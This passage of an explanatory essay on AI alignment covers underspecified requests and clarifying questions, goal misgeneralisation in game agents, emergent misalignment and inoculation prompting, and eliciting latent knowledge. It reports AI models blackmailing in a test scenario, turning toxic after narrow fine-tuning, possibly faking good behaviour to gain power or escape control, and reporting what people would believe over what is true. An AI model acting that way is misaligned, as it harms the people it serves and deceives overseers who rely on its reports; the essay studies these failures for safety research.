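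Nine models scored between 43.1% and 67.0% for proactivity and between 52.1% and 67.6% for the finished work. Kimi K2.5 was the least proactive, at 43.1%, but scored 61.6% for finished work, higher than several other models. It could do the work once the user had spelled everything out. When handing over legal matters, the models met 84.1% of the requirements for the finished work but dealt with only 38.1% of the hidden requirements before the user raised them. They could draft the document, but left the user to mention missing materials and follow-up steps.

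When the researchers removed earlier related sessions for three of the models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and the score for finished work by 2.5. The models had evidently been using past conversations to fill in what the user left out. Grice's account relies on this kind of shared background, and an assistant that starts every conversation from scratch has much less of it.

### Vague questions to research agents

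Most of these benchmarks use requirements that their designers decided to hide. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began with what real users had left out. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. In 176 cases, the user's final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these first questions, 45% left out scope (such as a period or population), 37% left out the precise technical term, and 33% left out preferences about the answer.

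Wen and colleagues then made vaguer versions of questions from three existing benchmarks by removing the same kinds of information. They gave both versions to three agents and scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. Leaving out the scope or blurring a technical term usually made the answers significantly worse. Leaving out preferences did less harm, often not a significant amount. Some loss was unavoidable, since no agent could know that a question was meant to cover only one country without being told. The scores therefore mostly measure how much worse answers get when an agent proceeds without asking for the missing information.

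For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly. A user who asks a vague question may therefore get a well-supported answer to a different question, and checking the references won't reveal the mismatch.

The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their searches contained fewer of the user's words and more terms that came from neither the user nor any document the agent had found, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap from what they had learned in training. The searches were also broader, but the agents made no more use of what they found.

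A model may be able to detect missing information and still not check for it unprompted. That could explain why the research agents' behaviour seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that models almost always recognise a gap. Huang and colleagues asked the models directly how much was missing, while the research agents had a report to write and nobody had asked them about gaps.

In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that did not notice the vagueness. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed it mainly when it was serious, which would explain the difference. The score also does not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see it and correct it.

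### Giving a model both sides of the misunderstanding

The third rent chatbot did better than the second because it had information about what the customer assumed about it. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can use this kind of information, following the earlier theory of goal alignment. They generated 500 planning problems in five standard settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each, a person wants a robot to achieve several goals but has told it only some of them, and has false beliefs about the robot's starting situation. The language model has to name all the person's goals, given the robot's true situation, the situation the person imagines, the stated goals and the plan the person expects the robot to follow.

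The plan is good evidence of what the person wants. If it includes calibrating a camera and the stated goals don't need one, the person probably wants a picture. In one of the settings, a model asked whether the person intended the robot to photograph an objective, since the plan included calibrating the camera for it.

In the first experiment, the models had to answer without any help from the person. With the better of two prompts, Gemma-4-26B found 30% to 49% of the hidden goals, depending on the setting, and Qwen3.5-27B found 44% to 75%. (Two other models left many problems unfinished.) Even when the models found most of the goals, they often got the problem wrong because they missed one or added goals that the person didn't have. Qwen, the stronger of the two, named exactly the right set of goals in 12% to 52% of problems.

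None of the models asked a question in this experiment. Sikes and Sreedharan take this as evidence that models rarely ask unprompted. But both prompts told the model to give its final answer in a particular format, and neither offered it a chance to ask, so a model that followed the instructions would have asked no questions.

In the second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions for the person. Another language model, DeepSeek, played the person and had access to the true goals. Each model then tried again, with the answers added to an otherwise identical prompt. The table shows the share of hidden goals each model found before and after receiving the answers.

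| Setting | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Making children's snacks | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Delivering packages | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Planetary rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Gemma improved in all five settings, while Qwen got slightly worse in four. With the second prompt, Qwen improved in four of the five, mostly by small amounts, so its results depend on wording that shouldn't matter. The sets of problems the models finished also differ slightly between the two experiments.

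Even Gemma's gains are hard to interpret. DeepSeek sometimes listed all the goals, so the model only had to copy them. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the list in the robot's file was complete, although the exercise depended on the list being incomplete. A real customer probably wouldn't reply with a full list of formal goals, but might well be mistaken or vague. Both models also added unwanted goals more often after reading the answers. The share of Qwen's answers with at least one extra goal rose from 11% to 36%. In the rent example, this would be like asking the customer which card to use and concluding that they also want next month's rent paid in advance.

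The experiments show that a model can still fail to infer what a person wants when the person's beliefs are written out for it. Most chatbots have to guess the beliefs too. But the models tested were fairly small, and Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial ones.

### Interruptions, users who don't know, and training

These results don't by themselves show that models should ask more, because many of the tests penalize questions little or not at all. *π-BENCH* gives the same credit for asking about a requirement as for meeting it unprompted, so an agent could get a perfect proactivity score by asking a separate question about every detail. The benchmark also counts turns, and the models with higher proactivity generally needed fewer of them, which suggests that they weren't doing this. Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome and list this as a limitation. In medicine,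 for example, one question may be about the patient's age, while another may require an invasive test to answer.

When an agent works alone, how much a question delays the work depends a good deal on when the agent asks it. If a developer starts a coding agent just before going to lunch, a question in the first minute may take seconds to answer, but one asked after ten minutes can stop all work for an hour.

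Asking everything at the start would reduce interruptions but may produce worse questions. In Huang and colleagues' logic and gene-regulation problems, models with a fixed number of questions often got more of the information they needed if they could spread the questions over several turns. In the medical problems, one finding determined which question was relevant next, and models that asked the right questions in the wrong order were less accurate. For example, the rent chatbot doesn't need the card number until the customer has chosen to pay by card.

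The user may also be unable to answer. People use research agents for subjects they don't know well, so someone who wrote "pain relievers" may never have heard of the more precise term that would improve the search, and asking "which drug class do you mean?" won't help them. The agent could explain two or three options and ask which is closest, or search first and return with a better question. Offering options may influence what users want if they had no settled preference, but it at least gives them a question they can answer.

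A sensible assistant would therefore look up whatever it can, such as a year of rent payments, and ask only when the user alone has the information and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The research agents instead seem to search the literature more widely for information that only the user has. Wen and colleagues argue that developers will have to train agents to distinguish information they can look up from information they need to ask for, and that suitable examples are hard to get.

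Training may be part of the reason models ask so little. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi blame the way developers collect ratings. Raters usually compare two replies to the same message without seeing what would happen next, so a direct answer looks more useful than a question, even if the question would have led to a much better answer. A model trained on these ratings will learn to guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose continuing the conversation before rating the reply, so that a question gets credit for the answer it leads to. Someone has to supply the user's side of that conversation, and at the scale of training that will usually be another language model, which may list everything the user wants or make up facts, as DeepSeek did.

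## Why can training on correct examples teach the wrong rule?

A chatbot trained on correct rent payments may learn "use whichever account has the most money" instead of "use the credit card", if both rules fit every example. Nobody would notice until a customer's savings exceeded their credit limit. Rechecking the examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

### The coin at the end of the level

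In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in reinforcement learning. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin. The level layouts varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

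The agent was still good at getting through levels, so this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in new situations but follows an unintended rule that, like the intended one, fitted the training examples. An agent that got stuck because the new levels looked unfamiliar would instead have failed to carry its abilities over. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters, using an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds and another of what earns reward. Improving the first model makes the agent less clumsy in new places, but if the second model is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

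A success rate alone may not reveal that an agent has learned the wrong rule. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for coins. Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, and the trained agent moved past those that didn't.

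Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for telling the two faults apart. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. One calculation averages over possible goals R, weighted by how plausible each is beforehand, and the other averages over fixed ways of reacting, d, which needn't serve any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger on average. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers had to judge the video game agents by watching them.

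Even "go to the end" only approximately described what the system had learned. The system had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor and the critic had generalized differently from the same examples, and neither had learned a rule that involved the coin.

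### Why more of the same examples don't help

Bayes's rule shows what the training levels can and can't establish. For a learner choosing between the two rules,

P(coin | levels) / P(end | levels) = [P(levels | coin) / P(levels | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)].

The last ratio is the prior odds, or how much more likely "get the coin" was than "go to the end" before training. The middle ratio compares how well the two rules explain the rewards. In a level with the coin at the end, both rules explain the rewards equally well, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying 100,000 of these ratios still gives 1, so training on 100,000 such levels leaves the odds unchanged.

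Suppose one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere else. A random set of 1,000 levels then has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of these, and a developer would need around 3,000 levels to be 95% sure of including at least one. One may not be enough if the learner allows for errors in the data. For example, a learner might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "go to the end" and assume that 1% of rewards are recorded wrongly. One level with the coin elsewhere favours the coin rule by 99 to 1, which still leaves odds of about 10 to 1 for the wrong rule. A second such level changes the odds to about 10 to 1 for the coin rule.

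A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, and its closest equivalent to a prior is its inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training method to arrive at some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the wrong rule often has an advantage here because it uses simpler features or receives feedback more often. In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

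Some biases have no obvious connection to difficulty. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and a designer who had never imagined a gem might not have decided. The agent still has to go somewhere, so its inductive bias determines which object it chooses.

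### Breaking the tie

The most direct remedy is to include training examples where the rules lead to different outputs. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin in new levels, and more variation helped further.

The examples don't have to resemble every case the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports an agent that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level and then coped with coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation, because the agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a larger and larger area around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though it often missed the cheese. The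 number of examples a developer needs to separate the right rule from the wrong one evidently depends on how strongly the system favours the wrong rule, which is hard to know in advance.

The developer also has to think of the wrong rule, or vary the examples so widely that they exclude it by luck. A bank that had thought of "use the account with the most money" could easily add some customers with large savings, but examples against a rule nobody has thought of are much harder to add.

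A better reward function wouldn't have helped in the coin game, because the existing one was right. Shah and colleagues' main argument is that correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals. The robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards scored well on the reward its owner had written, so the fault was in the instruction, whereas the coin agent scores badly on its reward whenever the coin moves. To find out which fault a system has, a developer can check whether the unwanted behaviour scores high or low on the written reward.

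That test requires a written reward that covers new cases. A developer who has only labelled examples cannot run the test, and it may be impossible to tell whether the examples were poor instructions or the model generalized badly from good ones.

### People extend the same examples differently

If several rules fit the examples, a person and a model will agree on new cases only if they prefer the same rule. Psychologists have used the number game, devised by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum in the 1990s, to study which rules people prefer. Players see a few numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judge which other numbers belong to it.

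Suppose the numbers run up to 100 and the first example is 16. It fits both "powers of two" (six numbers, from 2 to 64) and "even numbers" (fifty numbers). If someone picked the example at random from the numbers that fit the rule, the chance of getting 16 was 1/6 for powers of two and 1/50 for even numbers, so the example favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. If the next three are 8, 2 and 64, the ratio grows to about 4,800 to 1, because drawing only powers of two from the even numbers would be an unlikely coincidence. Examples can therefore separate rules that both fit them, provided the learner considers how someone chose the examples. This may not help if the coincidence is real. If a game's designer cared only about the coin but put it at the end of every level, the same reasoning could favour the wrong rule, "go to the end of the level".

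Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people with language models on this game in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. A Bayesian model described people's answers better than it described the language models' answers. People moved flexibly between rules, such as powers of two, and similarity, such as numbers close to 16, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules. People also generalised from a single example, whereas the language models needed more than one. A person who gives one example and thinks the point is obvious may therefore be wrong about what a model will infer from it, at least in a game about whole numbers.

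*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews broader differences in how people and machines generalise. It attributes people's success with few examples to common-sense, often causal, knowledge of how objects and other people behave. Statistical systems usually learn from correlations, which they can find in far more data than a person could read. People overgeneralise when they stereotype, and language models do so when they make up facts.

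The review also explains that the main mathematical results on generalisation assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. When they don't, there are no guarantees in general. An agent that learned "go to the end" would still satisfy the standard guarantees, because they cover only levels with the coin at the end.

Ilievski and colleagues say that for people and AI to work together effectively, the results of their generalisation must match, but the processes need not. This is a reasonable statement of what people need, but it is incomplete as advice on how to check for it, because results can match on every case anyone has tried even when the processes differ. Knowing something about the process is one of the few ways to learn about the cases no one has tried.

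### Following instructions, or sounding like someone who does

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early and fairly thorough study of this problem in language models. It tested reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, on 69 pairs of datasets. In each pair, the training set differed from the test set in subject, difficulty or some other way. The results looked excellent at first. A version of the language model LLaMA trained only to judge answers about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history.

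The researchers then wrote examples to distinguish following the instruction from following a competing rule. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name a barking animal without writing in all capitals, even though an answer in all capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed when the prompt offered money, or a free personal trainer, for a wrong answer. They seemed to give higher scores to what a typical character in internet text would say, which here would be the answer that earns the reward. They also tended to give higher scores to responses that a language model considers probable. This partly explains the good score on history, because correct answers to ordinary questions are often the probable ones.

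To tell whether a model lacked an ability or had learned the wrong rule, Clymer and colleagues divided its accuracy after training on one set by the best accuracy it could reach after training on the target set. A model that scores 60% where it could have scored 80% has shown 75% of its ability. Methods that acted on the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training, but they did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs. Much stronger models have replaced the 2023 versions of LLaMA, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The good result on history is still a reminder that a test can look demanding and fail to distinguish between the rules that matter.

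### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more dramatic case. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned language models on replies containing code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.) The models learned to write insecure code, but also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

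Their control experiments suggest why. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The replies in the teaching version are also flawed, but the user's request gives an innocent reason for the flaws. Without that reason, the replies fit both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people", and the models moved towards the second.

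Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

Researchers disagree about what changes inside the models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that found a "toxic persona", a single direction in a model's internal activity that strongly controls how misaligned its answers are. Another study found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop much the same internal representation of misalignment. On this account, the model has adopted a bad character whose traits it had already learned from its pretraining text.

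Tagade and colleagues think that training disrupts the model's good character without replacing it with a coherent bad one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. In nearly every case, the models also became no better than chance at picking their own summary of an article from a pair. Deliberately confusing a model about which summaries were its own made the misalignment worse, which is some evidence that the confusion contributes to the misalignment.

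Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain with either account. Training on unpopular tastes raised GPT-4.1's average score across four measures of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. A second round of training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the model was trained on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Almost any sensible training seems able to reduce this model's misalignment. The order of training also matters. For one of the other models, correct financial advice was among the best remedies when it came after risky financial advice, but it made the eventual misalignment worse when it came first.

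*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and examines instead whether the broad change would be surprising from the original model's point of view. It also cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If that argument is right, this resembles the coin game, where the examples fitted two rules and training more easily produced the unintended one. But a developer can see the coin in the game, while few people would have guessed that a taste for bad recorder music and a willingness to cause harm were closely linked in a language model.

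### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues call their remedy inoculation prompting. Before training, they add an instruction to the examples, asking for the very behaviour they don't want. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

Their simplest test used maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. The researchers wanted only the capitals, so they inoculated against Spanish by putting "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When tested without that sentence, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

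The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced harmful answers to other questions in three settings, including the one about unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect on harmful answers.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it. Training lowers a loss equal to −ln p, where p is the probability of the behaviour in the example. The loss is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The push on the model's choice of language is proportional to 1 − p, which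 falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

They tested this idea by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. An inoculation that relied on this invented association worked only after that training, as expected if the instruction has to bring out the trait to have an effect. The same reasoning explains why training on insecure code was harmless when the code was requested for teaching. The request already accounted for the flaws.

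But a model that has learned "speak Spanish when told to" still has to apply that rule to new instructions. Tan and colleagues noticed that "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although they had never trained with that sentence. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026), training led models to identify themselves as Adolf Hitler. Inoculation with an instruction to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century stopped this completely when there was no instruction at test time, and cut misaligned answers from 11% to 2%. With that instruction restored, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Slight paraphrases also brought back high rates, and some other instructions raised misaligned answers to 13%, above the rate for models without inoculation.

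Some of the triggers look harmless, so a customer typing to a chatbot could set one off by accident. After a different inoculation, an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the instructions most likely to revive the behaviour produce internal activity similar to the inoculation's, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the wording does. A developer who can inspect the model may therefore be able to find some triggers in advance.

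In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every instruction containing an invented word for the inoculation increased misalignment, although such a word might seem safer because no customer would ever type it. Instructions that negated the word often increased misalignment too, as did English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. The models had learned to react to the word more than to its meaning in the sentence.

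### Training on the rule and the reasons for it

A developer can write the intended rule down and train the model on that text, rather than relying on the model to infer the rule from examples. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposed a version of this called model spec midtraining. The post argues that demonstrations of good behaviour leave open how the model should generalise from them, especially when the aim is to teach complicated principles. The method therefore adds a stage after the original training on general text and before the training on demonstrations. In this added stage, the model is trained on a large and varied set of artificial documents that discuss what its written specification requires and why. In Bayesian terms, the documents change the prior odds of the possible rules, so the model then infers a different rule from the same demonstrations.

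*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to train a model to follow a written constitution, then studies what happens when later training rewards misbehaviour. The researchers first fine-tune a model on artificial documents describing the constitution's rules. Next, they collect answers that a model gave while it could see the constitution, keep those whose reasoning and conclusions agree with it, and train on them with the constitution removed, so that the model learns to behave well without the reminder. Finally, another model checks new answers against the constitution and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The last two stages still rely on examples and scores, which could fit some rule other than the written one.

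The best evidence that this kind of training helps comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. In one test scenario, Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Training them on very similar scenarios reduced the blackmail significantly, but didn't improve their results on a separate automated assessment of their behaviour. In its fuller account, Anthropic calls such fixes risky because they make a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably did improve the models' behaviour, though this material looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic says the documents and stories together cut the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

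Anthropic also found that demonstrations often weren't enough, and that it helped to train Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. According to a secondary summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on versions that included ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. The summary also reports that 3 million tokens of advice to people in difficult situations worked as well as 85 million tokens of material imitating the test.

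These are a developer's results on its own models, mostly by its own measures, and a drop in one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about the others. A plausible reason for them, however, is that the same demonstrations fit both "don't blackmail the executive in this email" and "don't harm people to get your way", while an explanation states only the second. The model still has to extend that explanation to new cases, so explaining the rule moves the problem to a more general level without removing it. Even so, that may be a considerable improvement if models share more of our understanding of "harm" than of any particular list of forbidden actions.

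### Does human writing make the intended rule likely?

This last point is the subject of a larger dispute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce systems with a complicated mix of strange motives that happened to earn reward in training. They compare training with natural selection, which selected only for reproduction but produced people who care about other things. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that people pursue food and love more than the largest possible number of descendants.

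The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the comparison with evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Evolution could not have made people pursue genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns from human writing what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful, so the later training can build on these concepts. He admits that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But he thinks that early understanding makes the intended motives more likely, and points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to unfamiliar requests. He argues that people who treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should take the good behaviour into account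 too.

Experiments on reward models and on emergent misalignment complicate this argument. Human writing makes many rules easy to learn, including some wrong ones. A model that prefers the answer a person would give for $100 has learned a very human rule. A model that goes from writing bad code to playing a villain has also learned a human pattern, since many characters in stories are bad in several ways at once. "Say what a person would believe" is another easy rule, and it differs from "say what is true". Pretraining on human text may therefore make a model's mistakes more recognisable without making the intended rule the most likely one.

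Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current systems would look strange if we really understood them. His main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that this strangeness need not be fatal. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. Some strangeness may also do little harm if developers want systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, rather than systems that reshape the world according to their own values. He concedes that strangeness makes a system's behaviour harder to predict in new cases.

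### Cases nobody can safely test

Moving the coin was easy, and if the agent ran past it, the researchers could train another one. For very capable systems, the inputs that would show which rule a system learned may be too dangerous to use. Carlsmith, in an earlier essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls an input dangerous if it gives a system a real chance of escaping human control. "Follow instructions" and "follow instructions until there is a chance to escape" produce the same behavior on every safe input. A developer can't safely test for the difference by giving the system that chance, because a bad result might be impossible to undo.

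He breaks the problem into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour in order to be given more power.
3. Make sure that following instructions carries over to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful power-seeking.

He considers the fourth step comparatively easy, since most sensible instructions plainly forbid sabotage or theft. The second step worries him most, because a system that fakes good behaviour convincingly will pass the same tests as one that actually behaves well.

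If the first two steps succeed, the third looks more like an ordinary problem of generalisation, which developers can practise on. Carlsmith imagines a system that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. It has a button that would give it more computing power and so help with almost any task, and its developers have trained it never to press the button. To predict whether it will hold back when it first meets a Dolphins fan, the developers can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and then test the system on them. If it passes, they can be fairly confident about Dolphins fans too. He acknowledges that this works because one group of fans is much like another. A real opportunity to seize power may differ from every safe test in ways that matter, particularly if the system has become more capable since the tests. He therefore recommends that developers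 increase a system's abilities while it has access only to safe inputs, and test it again before exposing it to anything dangerous.

The closest equivalent to moving the coin would be for developers to make a system believe it had a chance to escape when it didn't, and see what it did. But a system cleverer than its testers might recognise the fake. If it then behaved well, its behaviour would be consistent with both "never take such a chance" and "never take one that looks like a test".

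## What if the model's concepts are not the person's?

"Pay my rent" works as an instruction only if the customer and the chatbot have compatible concepts. The customer thinks of the rent being paid as a single event. The chatbot may track several: the money leaves the customer's account, it reaches the landlord's bank, and some days later that bank can no longer send it back. When one happens, the others nearly always do too, so the customer has never had to choose between them. If a payment bounces, the chatbot needs a way to decide which event "paid" refers to.

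A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. The agent that ran past the coin learned the wrong rule, but its designers could easily state both that rule and the right one. If a system's ontology is very different from ours, even the right rule may be impossible to state simply in the system's terms.

### Is translation the central problem?

Some alignment researchers think this translation is the central problem of their field. They imagine software with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of every particle on Earth. It could predict any physical event by following the particles, so it would not need the concept "tree". Someone who wanted it to plant an oak would still have to define an oak in terms the software uses. On this view, as computing power and data become cheaper, predicting what will happen gets easier, and the main difficulty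 left is saying what we want.

Translating a person's concepts into the model's by hand would be like programming in assembly code, one machine operation at a time. Examples help only if the learner already knows how to extend them. Korean speakers who don't know they are in an English lesson may not learn what "tree" means from someone who points at trees and says the word. Rewarding the learner for good translations requires someone who can check them. The system could do the translating itself, but it would first have to understand the request to translate, which also uses human concepts.

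Critics reply that no real system will resemble this software. With limited computing power, a system can't follow every particle, so it will model the world at several levels at once, as people do, and "tree" may well be among its concepts. Defenders of the argument accept this, but say that a system's high-level concepts make translation easier only if they resemble ours, and we can't assume that they do. The critics' point seems stronger for language models than for systems that learn from raw sensor data, because language models learn from text written using human concepts. But a model could learn to use a word as people do and still rely on something other than the human concept in its calculations.

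The two sides also disagree about how useful a mostly correct translation is. The optimists argue that if a system acts slowly and people can undo what it does, they might catch 95% of the problems and use the improved system to help build a better one. The pessimists answer that most of the value and most of the danger lie in the remaining cases, which are too rare to show up in testing. People who know that a translation is 95% correct still don't know which parts are wrong. The optimists have a good case for rent payments, because a landlord who isn't paid will soon complain. Their case is weaker when people would see the same evidence whether or not something had gone wrong.

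### Two ways to answer the same question

Paul Christiano examines that harder case in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines a system that learns to do a task and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that its answers to harder questions will also reflect the information it has.

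Suppose the rent chatbot learns to answer "Has my rent gone through?" It might consult its own model of the payment and translate the result into the customer's terms. Or it might predict what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, such as a green tick in the banking app. The two methods give the same answer for ordinary payments and for payments that fail with an error message. Then the landlord closes the account. The app still shows a green tick, but the chatbot's model of the payment implies that the money will come back on Thursday. The first method now gives "no" and the second "yes". A chatbot using the second method still has the information about the refund, and might even schedule other bills around it while telling the customer that the rent has gone through.

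Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call the first method the direct translator and the second the human simulator. Latent knowledge is what a model uses in its calculations but people can't see in its output. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. A prediction model takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
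2. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.
3. Some of these sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model must represent the interference somewhere in its calculations.
4. A second component, the reporter, has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

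If the prediction model records what is at each point in space, a direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they count as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the footage to predict what a person watching it would believe. If the reporter is a human simulator, asking it questions adds no protection, because any plan whose footage would fool a person also gets a good report.

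### A hundred predictable mistakes

Mistakes in the training answers can make training favour a simulator over an honest translator. Suppose people label 10,000 yes/no questions about payments and get 100 wrong because they always answer "yes" when they see a green tick. A perfectly honest and well-informed translator answers those 100 correctly and scores 99% because the labels are wrong. A simulator that has learned how people use the tick reproduces their mistakes and scores 100%.

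This happens only because the labellers' mistakes are predictable. If the mistakes had been random, neither method could have matched the wrong labels, and both would have scored about 99%.

Removing most of the mistaken examples can still leave strong evidence for the simulator. Suppose the developer finds 95 of them and drops them from the training set, and the learner assumes that 1% of labels are wrong at random. Each remaining mistake favours the simulator by 99 to 1, and the five together by about 9.5 billion to 1. Training could still produce the honest translator if it favoured that method even more strongly. A few unusual examples helped the intended rule in the coin game, but here they count against it. If the developer removes all 100, the remaining labels favour neither method. Correcting the labels would do more, because a payment with a green tick and the label "no" counts against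 this simulator. But the developer has to know the right answers, and a simulator that imitated the developer's better-informed judgment would fit the corrected labels too.

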